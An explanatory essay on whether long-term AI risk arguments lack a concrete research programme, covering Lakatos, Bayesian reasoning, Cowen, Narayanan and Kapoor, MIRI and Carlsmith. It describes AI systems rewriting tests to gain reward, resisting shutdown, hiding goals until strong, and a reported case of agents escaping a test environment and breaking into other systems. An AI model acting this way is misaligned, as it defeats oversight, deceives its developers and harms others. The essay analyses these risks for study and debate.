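# The objection that long-term AI risk arguments lack a concrete research programme

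## What does the objection say?

Since the 1960s, researchers and philosophers have argued that future AI systems, much more capable than today's, could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics object that these long-term AI risk arguments lack a concrete research programme. They mean several things by this, often together: that nobody has described how the catastrophe would come about, that nothing anyone could observe beforehand would count for or against it, or that scientists can't yet do useful work on it. These complaints would show different things if true, and someone could fully accept one of them and still have good reason to worry.

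### The standard risk argument

Most versions run through four steps:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people at the things that give people power over their surroundings, such as planning, science and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People cannot correct the systems or switch them off once the problem shows.
4. The loss is permanent, because nobody remains who could try again.

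Misalignment usually means a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. A related term, reward hacking, means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. For example, developers might train a system to repair software by rewarding it whenever the software passes a set of tests. A system that rewrites the tests so that everything passes earns the same reward as one that makes the repair. Reward hacking is not enough to support the standard argument, which is about systems with lasting goals, because a system can exploit a bad test without having a goal that lasts beyond it.

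*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the argument for long-term AI risk back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Nearly everything written since is about that condition. The writer Vernor Vinge named human extinction as a possible outcome in 1993. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, but it later turned to the dangers of such AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems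 with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Arguments for long-term AI risk rely heavily on two of Bostrom's ideas. His orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically be kinder. Instrumental convergence is his name for Omohundro's point that the same step can serve very different goals. Staying switched on, for example, helps with both making paperclips and curing cancer, so a system could resist shutdown without malice.

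MIRI's Nate Soares and colleagues showed how hard it is to specify the way a system should value being shut down. If a system ranks outcomes by a number, called utility, and acts to make that number as high as possible, designers who add an off button must choose the utility of a shutdown. The system does better by keeping people away from the button if that utility is too low, and by provoking them into pressing it if it is too high. Making the system exactly indifferent does not help either, according to Burden et al., because the system then has reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever one fails to pay off.

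That result is about systems that maximise utility. Burden et al. observe that humans are intelligent without obviously maximising anything, and they leave open whether very capable AI systems would be maximisers. The objection has never come only from people who dismiss catastrophic risk. Burden et al. are sympathetic to the field but describe its ideas from before 2000 as "purely speculative". The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

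The argument for long-term AI risk has kept much the same form since Bostrom. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a blog post of the same title. In his summary, Yudkowsky warns that an AI might soon exceed human abilities and then kill everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with".

### Lakatos on research programmes

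The objection draws on two meanings of "research programme". The ordinary meaning is a list of projects that somebody might fund. The technical meaning comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

Lakatos was trying to improve on Karl Popper, who counted a theory as scientific only if its defenders would specify in advance an observation that would refute it. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, replied that working scientists do not behave this way and are often right not to. When facts contradict a good theory, scientists usually call the facts an anomaly and carry on. Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. The theories in a series share a "hard core" of assumptions that researchers refuse to give up. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and researchers change these hypotheses when predictions fail.

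Newton's physics shows why the belt matters. An astronomer cannot predict what the night sky will look like from the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation alone. The prediction also requires assumptions about how many planets there are, how heavy they are and where they are. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, kept Newton's laws and changed the list of planets. He worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune the night he received it, 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted position.

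According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new theory in it predicts facts that its predecessors did not, and some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its revisions predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as new only if neither rival theories nor common sense would have led people to expect the same thing.

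Le Verrier later used the same reasoning for Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never confirmed it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. The two proposals had the same form, and people could tell only by looking through telescopes that the first was a discovery and the second an ad hoc fix.

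In Lakatos's terms, the four steps of the standard argument for AI risk resemble a hard core. They imply very little about what anyone will see next year. To make such predictions, a proponent has to add hypotheses, for example about how particular training methods shape what a system pursues, or how early signs of trouble would appear in weaker systems. A critic who demands that the bare claim "AI could end humanity" be falsifiable is therefore applying a standard that Newton's laws, on their own, would not meet either. It is fairer to ask for a record of added hypotheses that led to surprising predictions, some of which came true. The prediction that AI systems will sometimes misbehave would not count, since every software engineer expects bugs. Lakatos also asked for patience with young programmes, which he thought may need decades before they predict anything well, but only on the condition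 that defenders keep the record public.

### Three charges

The *missing pathway* charge is that a risk argument includes no specific sequence of technical and social steps from current AI to catastrophe. If nobody states the steps, nobody can assess how likely each one is, and a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe has little support. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this charge when he asks people worried about AI to produce a model.

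The investor Marc Andreessen makes an extreme version of the objection in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm a16z published in June 2023. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it cannot want anything because it is not alive, so it could never come to make such a decision. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the standard argument for AI risk requires systems that select actions by their results, and a system can do that without being alive, as a chess program does when it defends its king. Andreessen could fairly ask why a system should pursue anything so persistently outside a narrow game.

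Andreessen is better known for the *missing test* charge, that a risk argument predicts nothing observable before the catastrophe itself. He calls the position of those who fear extinction "non-scientific" and asks: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know a danger zone was near, and complains that people usually answer that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen. The founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, make the same charge in an essay.

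This charge concerns how confident anyone can be that a catastrophe is coming. If every observation beforehand is equally likely whether or not one is coming, then no observation can justify raising its probability from 10% to 90%. Nor can any observation justify lowering it to zero, which is a problem for Andreessen, whose essay opens by asserting that AI will not destroy the world.

The *missing agenda* charge is that no research people can do now would measurably reduce the risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of it in 2012, when he doubted that the Singularity Institute's work was making anyone safer. The charge arises partly from how the standard argument defines its terms. If a superintelligence can by definition always outwit people, it is hard to see what researchers could prepare that would still work against it.

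*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) is a position paper published in September 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns for accountability in automated systems. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object mainly to the confidence placed in estimates of those risks. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe come from polling experts about events without precedent, and are personal judgments presented as data. A footnote in the web version cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI extinction has "no reference class", meaning no set of similar past cases from which to count a frequency. The paper adds that even a 1% guess, multiplied by all future generations, outweighs every present harm.

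The AlgorithmWatch paper differs from the other critics on causal pathways. Loi and colleagues suspect that misalignment gets attention because its pathway is comparatively short and easy to model. They describe a longer one that they call comparably plausible, in which human rights violations erode democracy, states then fail to cooperate, and humanity cannot deal with threats to its existence. They grant that their suspicion of bias would need empirical research. But calling the longer pathway comparably plausible is a probability judgment not based on frequencies, which is the kind of estimate they object to. Their worry about resources also differs from the charge that there is no research agenda, because alignment research could work as hoped and still, on their view, draw too much money and attention away from discrimination and the working conditions of the people who train AI.

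The charges differ in how they affect the estimated value of research done now. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability which the research would remove, and *V* how bad the catastrophe would be. The research is then worth roughly *p* × *r* × *V*, minus its cost. The missing pathway charge is a reason to lower *p*. The missing agenda charge is a reason to lower *r*, and if *r* is zero, the research is worthless however high *p* is. The missing test charge is a reason to be less confident in any estimate of *p*, though it does not directly lower *p* or *r*.

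Actual arguments do better on some of these criteria than on others. Good's argument is weak on pathway, since he did not describe what an undocile machine would do to anybody. It is stronger on testing, because it implies that machines will become good at designing machines, and people can check whether that is happening. In a more recent kind of argument, a system picks up an unintended goal during training, behaves well while it is weak, and acts on the goal once it is strong. This pathway is fairly specific, but the argument is weak on testing because a harmless system would behave well too. Engineers could still work on restricting what any AI system can do without a person's approval, and these restrictions would be useful whether or not a given system was hiding something.

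The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system modifies itself and nobody gets a second chance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) lays out his reasoning premise by premise from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. If he is right, technical research on permanent control is close to hopeless, but that does not make catastrophe any less likely, and the obvious remedy is not to build such a system.

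Koçak and her co-authors used several language models together to break hundreds of these interviews into premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82% of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions they paired contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs, so the two sides do seem to be denying each other's claims. They differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over current facts. Across all topics, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, but fewer than one in ten of their factual ones. The interviews come from one podcast, and human coders checked the extracted reasoning for only thirty speakers. Still, the results suggest that critics are right to ask for pathways and tests, and that optimists should provide them too. Koçak and her colleagues also compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun,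 an AI researcher who expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as he thinks they always have. The two agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

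## What follows from a missing research programme, for belief and for action?

If nobody can describe a pathway from current AI to catastrophe, that is some evidence that there isn't one. This evidence is stronger if people would probably have found a pathway had one existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, gives the exact relationship.

### A worked example

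Call the hypothesis that the danger is real *H*, and whatever people observe *E*. Bayes' rule is then:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ [P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* given not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability someone gave the hypothesis before the observation. How far they should move from it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

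The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the danger has a 20% prior probability of being real, and no AI system yet exists that is capable enough to be worth studying. Researchers would then probably find no pathway even if the danger were real, say with probability 0.9, compared with 1.0 if it were not. Bayes' theorem gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%. The estimate barely falls because researchers had no sufficiently capable system to study.

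Now suppose that suitable systems exist and that competent people have searched them hard and found nothing. If the danger were real, they would probably have found something, so the chance of finding nothing is only 0.3, compared with 0.95 if there is no danger. Belief in the danger then falls to about 7%.

| Observation | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
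|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pathway, and no suitable systems to study | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 18% |
| No pathway, after a hard search of suitable systems | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 7% |
| Positive result from a discriminating test | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 78% |
| Positive result from a weak test | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 23% |

The hard search and the discriminating test use the same numbers. A test that comes out positive 70% of the time when the danger is real comes out negative the other 30%, so the same test could leave someone's belief at 7% after a negative result or 78% after a positive one. A critic who would take great comfort from a negative result therefore has to accept that a positive one would be alarming. With these numbers, a positive result has an 18% chance, and the two possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the original 20%. The same averaging holds for any test, so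 nobody can design one that they expect, on average, to lower their own belief.

A test is weak when harmless systems would produce the suspicious result nearly as often as dangerous ones, a common complaint about experiments on current models. Repeating a weak test helps less than it seems to. Five positive results would raise belief from 20% to about 35% only if their errors were independent, and five experiments with the same design probably share the same flaw.

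A critic of Good in 1965 had no machines to study, so he could infer almost nothing from the lack of a described pathway. Critics today can say that thousands of people have examined existing AI systems. Proponents answer that the dangerous systems have not been built yet. The two sides disagree about which row of the table applies, and the formula does not determine this.

### Cowen, Alexander and inferring safety from uncertainty

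Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change a belief. So someone who says that the future of AI is completely unpredictable has given no reason to think it will be safe. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who also works with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accused Tyler Cowen of inferring safety from unpredictability.

Cowen wrote in 2023 on his blog, *Marginal Revolution* (MR), that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other specific future, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, summarised this reasoning as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine". He then tried to build a better argument for Cowen, and used the example of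 a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should stay close to that low base rate. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and Alexander thinks the same is true of machines more intelligent than people. Counting about a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everyone, gives a rate close to zero, while counting the times that a more intelligent human species arose and the earlier one died out gives a rate close to 100%. Cowen had not made the argument needed to choose between them.

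Perhaps he meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Anyone can make the aliens look harmless this way by listing a hundred things they might want and giving each a 1% chance. The result depends on how finely the person divides the list.

Or perhaps he meant that we should disregard a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it did not spread either.

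Alexander is right about the inference, but his own rule for handling ignorance is not much better. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Extinction, permanent dictatorship and lasting prosperity cannot all have a 50% chance, since at most one of them will happen, so the rule's result also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. He estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but does not derive that figure in this essay.

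Cowen also had a reason for going ahead that does not depend on the probability. He thought holding still was no longer an option, because China would continue if the United States stopped. This is a claim about what governments can achieve, so someone could accept Alexander's 33% and still agree with it.

### Should speculative risks count in policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics whom Loi and colleagues cite, doubt that estimates like Alexander's should guide governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe two ways to ground a probability. One is to count similar past cases, as insurers do. The other is to use a reliable physical model, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike, which nobody has ever seen. They find neither basis for estimating the chance of AI extinction, and they call the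 remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events) put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. The superforecasters' record on ordinary events does not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. They calculate that a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell him apart from a perfect forecaster under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

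This is a strong case against trusting any particular number, but it does not show that evidence could never bring the two groups closer. If we treat the two medians loosely as priors, a positive result on the discriminating test from the worked example would raise 3% to about 30%, and 0.38% to about 5%. The groups would still disagree, but both would have good reason to act. Few people changed their minds in 2022, partly because nobody had such a test.

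A reader commenting on the essay asked whether the uncertainty applied to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that claim is not based on a count of past cases either. They answer this kind of objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, because they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can accept this principle about the use of power and still think the danger quite likely.

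*AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines a speculative risk as one where the true risk might be zero and further research could establish whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability depends mostly on how events will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to settle that. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it considers.

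The AI Futures Project, known for its forecasts of very rapid AI progress, replied that the distinction is incoherent. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the probability of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. The Project accepts that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is one of degree.

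I don't think the category is as incoherent as the Project makes out.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether more observation can settle a question, and for the asteroid YR4 it did. But their example also supports a point they don't make, which is that the usefulness of observation depends on what it requires and when the answer arrives. Astronomers could easily watch the asteroid, with seven years to spare. With AI, some of the most informative observations may require building the systems that the risk argument is about, and the answer could come too late to use.

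The Project's second objection is that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. It cites Cowen's March 2020 description of two camps on the coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while the other thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The first camp was right, but the example favours the Project's argument because infections were already rising and there had been pandemics before. The Project also gives an example of an unfounded fear, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, and says it asks only that people not treat great uncertainty as certainty of safety.

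The Project is only partly fair in taking Narayanan and Kapoor to be telling policymakers not to focus on speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research on AI risks, early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But they reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it.

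Many resilience measures would be useful on anyone's view, but not all. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition among developers and the open release of models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems, much as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

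In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Controls on nuclear weapons worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they say, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use the time to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has been slow to strengthen defences because many agencies have to work together. The essay is about people misusing AI, so it does not show that the same defences would hold against a misaligned system.

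### What is research worth if nobody has a good agenda?

The lack of a concrete research programme is not evidence against the danger itself. Rabies killed people before Louis Pasteur's vaccine of 1885, when doctors had no effective treatment for it. If anything, years of failed attempts to solve a problem are a small reason to think it is hard.

The lack of a research programme does lower the expected value of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that a proposed agenda has a 10% chance of applying to the systems that matter, and that it would cut the risk by a fifth if it did. The expected reduction is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, which would take the risk from 10% to 9.8%. With no applicable agenda, the risk would stay at 10%.

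In a world of eight billion people, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would save 16 million lives in expectation. But the 0.2 is the product of three guesses. If each guess is ten times too high, the estimate is a thousand times too high, and the expected number of lives saved falls to 16,000.

Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, raised a further problem with the first number. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action because the asteroid arrives whatever people do. AI risk exists only because people build AI, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. A 10% risk therefore means little until someone specifies what developers would do without the extra research. A funder can still use probabilities to compare two plans, provided it describes both, so the reader went too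 far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

A missing agenda may also strengthen the case for delay. If ten more years of work would raise the chance of having an applicable agenda from 10% to 50%, the same calculation gives a reduction of 1 percentage point instead of 0.2. This depends on what researchers can do during the delay. If they need more capable systems to study, halting capability development would also delay the research. If no agenda will ever apply, a temporary delay only postpones the catastrophe, though people alive in the meantime would still benefit. Delay also has downsides, such as medicines arriving ten years later.

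### Pascal's mugging

Calculations like these can go badly wrong when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. He is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability the victim assigns to the threat, the stranger can name a number of deaths large enough that the calculation favours paying. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation and refuse to pay.

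GiveWell's Karnofsky refused to let such arguments decide where donations should go. He had argued in 2011 that a donor should combine any estimate of a project's value with what is already known about projects in general, giving rougher estimates less weight. Suppose most projects do about zero good, give or take 1 unit, and someone estimates a new project at *X* units with an error that is also about *X*. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). An estimate of 10 units shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01, so the more extravagant claim counts for less. This result depends on the bell curve, under which hugely valuable projects are practically impossible. If a few such projects do exist, the discount should be smaller.

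Narayanan and Kapoor share Loi and colleagues' worry that counting all future lives lets a small risk of extinction outweigh everything else. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite.

The Pascal's mugging objection works against a donor who thinks a project has one chance in a trillion of mattering and funds it for the sake of all future generations. It is weak against Alexander, because his estimate of 33% is high enough that the people alive today are reason enough to worry. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but their objection there is to how the 1% was estimated. If astronomers reported a well-measured 1% chance of an asteroid killing billions, few people would dismiss the warning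 as Pascal's mugging.

### MIRI's case for stopping

MIRI accepts much of what critics say about the missing agenda but draws the opposite conclusion to most of those critics. After years of technical work, MIRI (2024) made policy and communications its top focus, explaining in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent extinction. Its research leadership has put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act soon.

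MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could "correctly identify adequate solutions". Part of the difficulty is that researchers might propose a solution that works but have no way to tell it apart from one that only seems to. MIRI concludes that the world should delay superintelligence for a long time through a global ban.

The argument for a ban needs more than a missing research agenda. If the risk were one in a million, nobody would ban a valuable technology because a remedy was lacking. MIRI has to show separately that the danger is very likely, that a ban could be enforced, and that it would do more good than harm. Critics who accept that the agenda is missing but reject MIRI's conclusion usually dispute that the danger is very likely. MIRI's doubts about recognising a solution also make its confidence harder to defend. If nobody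 can test beforehand whether a superintelligence would be safe, MIRI's 90% estimate has to rest on theory, and critics can ask how anyone has tested that theory.

MIRI has at least said what stopping would involve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it proposes building an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then using it to halt work at the frontier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use current, safe applications. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that falling costs would require ever harsher enforcement. They also expect that if only a few companies could build advanced models, only those companies'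 researchers would have the access needed for safety research.

A halt also needs a condition for ending it. An October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. It set two conditions for lifting the ban, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*: broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientists could reach that agreement only by finding some way to check. A ban can therefore allow time to develop a research agenda, but somebody still has to develop one unless the ban is to be permanent.

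### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if it ever becomes necessary.

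The signatories say that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because its competitors would gain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

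Signatures are weak evidence about the size of the danger. The signatories see unreleased systems, but they chose to sign, and by one count they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they also disagree. One OpenAI signatory wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown, and another wrote that they did not favour stopping.

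People can support the letter without agreeing on a probability, because preparing to slow down requires far less sacrifice than slowing down. Even Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But they would want to know who could use these tools and on what grounds. In their 2026 essay, they warn that such powers tend to grow, and ask anyone who proposes them to state the limits in advance. The letter contains no such limits and no account of what evidence should lead anyone to slow down.

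MIRI's Nate Soares complained from the other side of the debate that the letter was "softpedaling". He said that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is fair if the experts' estimates are as well founded as an engineer's, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are.

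In the worked example, a discriminating test has an 18% chance of raising belief from 20% to 78%. If the means of slowing down take years to build, someone has to start building them before the result comes in. With only the weak test, belief ends up at 23% or 16%, and neither figure would help a government much in deciding whether to slow down. A Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes gave a similar reason for wanting the option to slow down, writing that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

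## How specific must a pathway to catastrophe be?

In 2023, Tyler Cowen said on the podcast *EconTalk* that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and that after about twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, transcribes his remarks. He compared AI with COVID and climate change, where people can judge a model's assumptions and test the model against data. The episode summary, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adds that he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom for the sake of a risk that is far from certain.

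The simplest epidemic model shows what Cowen has in mind. Each infected person infects *R* others, so if *R* is 2, ten cases lead to twenty more, then forty, then eighty. Epidemiologists can estimate *R* from the early cases, long before hospitals fill up, and can see within weeks whether the model is going wrong. So Cowen is asking for written assumptions and early data that could contradict them.

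One reader of the forum post built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can supervise them. The reader sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was interesting but not evidence. A model can produce such a decline in alignment simply because its builder assumed that deception overtakes supervision at some point.

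Some parts of the problem are easier to express in equations. Another person who took up the challenge offered $300 for an explicit model of self-improvement, because much of the risk argument depends on whether one system could improve itself fast enough to overtake everybody else. In the factory-building game *Factorio*, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, can also improve itself by repeatedly recompiling its own code with more thorough optimisation. Each version should be slightly better than the last, but nobody expects the improvement to accelerate.

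A single number can express the difference. Suppose that capability *C* grows at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *a* × *C*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *a* is a constant and *k* measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. If *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *k* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and if *k* is 0.5, each takes about 41% more. Researchers can try to estimate *k* from data, so a model like this could meet Cowen's standard. But it covers only the step from capable AI to much more capable AI, and says nothing about what such a system would pursue or whether people could stop it.

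Other replies rejected the demand. One commenter thought that any mathematical model would be a pretence of knowledge, since nobody knows where the technology will lead or what preferences an advanced AI would have. This accepts Cowen's description of the field, so the only remaining question is what to conclude from it. Scott Alexander had already attacked Cowen's conclusion.

A more pointed reply was to imagine someone making the same demand ten million years ago. Suppose somebody claims that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals live on different continents, a sloth would win a fight, and there is no trend of apes killing more sloths. The person can only make the case by telling speculative stories, for example that the apes' descendants will invent weapons. Ground sloths are now extinct, and human hunting is one suspected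 cause.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the missing model as evidence of safety, because it shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it. It does not show that AI is such a danger, and its example was picked with hindsight. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

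### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One commenter replying to Cowen offered the report as an existing model, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Carlsmith breaks the risk into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

The claims are about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models are reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

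| Claim | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Chance that this and all earlier claims hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
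| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He bases the first estimate on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for in the report. For the second, he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the jobs people want done. His 20% doubt comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs might do those jobs without forming an APS system.

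Carlsmith finds the third claim much harder to judge. Developers using machine learning search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, and they do not directly control or understand its objectives. That makes it hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The comparison with dangerous systems also matters, because an obviously dangerous system would attract few buyers. One that pretended to be safe would attract more, but Carlsmith calls such pretence "a fairly specific behavior". The system would have to care about being deployed and gain enough from it, and its testers would have to miss the deception.

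The trillion dollars in the fourth claim is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so this claim requires that people respond to them badly. He thinks that is likely enough, because less careful developers would press ahead and put pressure on their competitors. The fifth claim is that a disaster of that size would escalate to the permanent disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith says that things would look dire by then but that the world might still start to respond effectively. He admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth claim.

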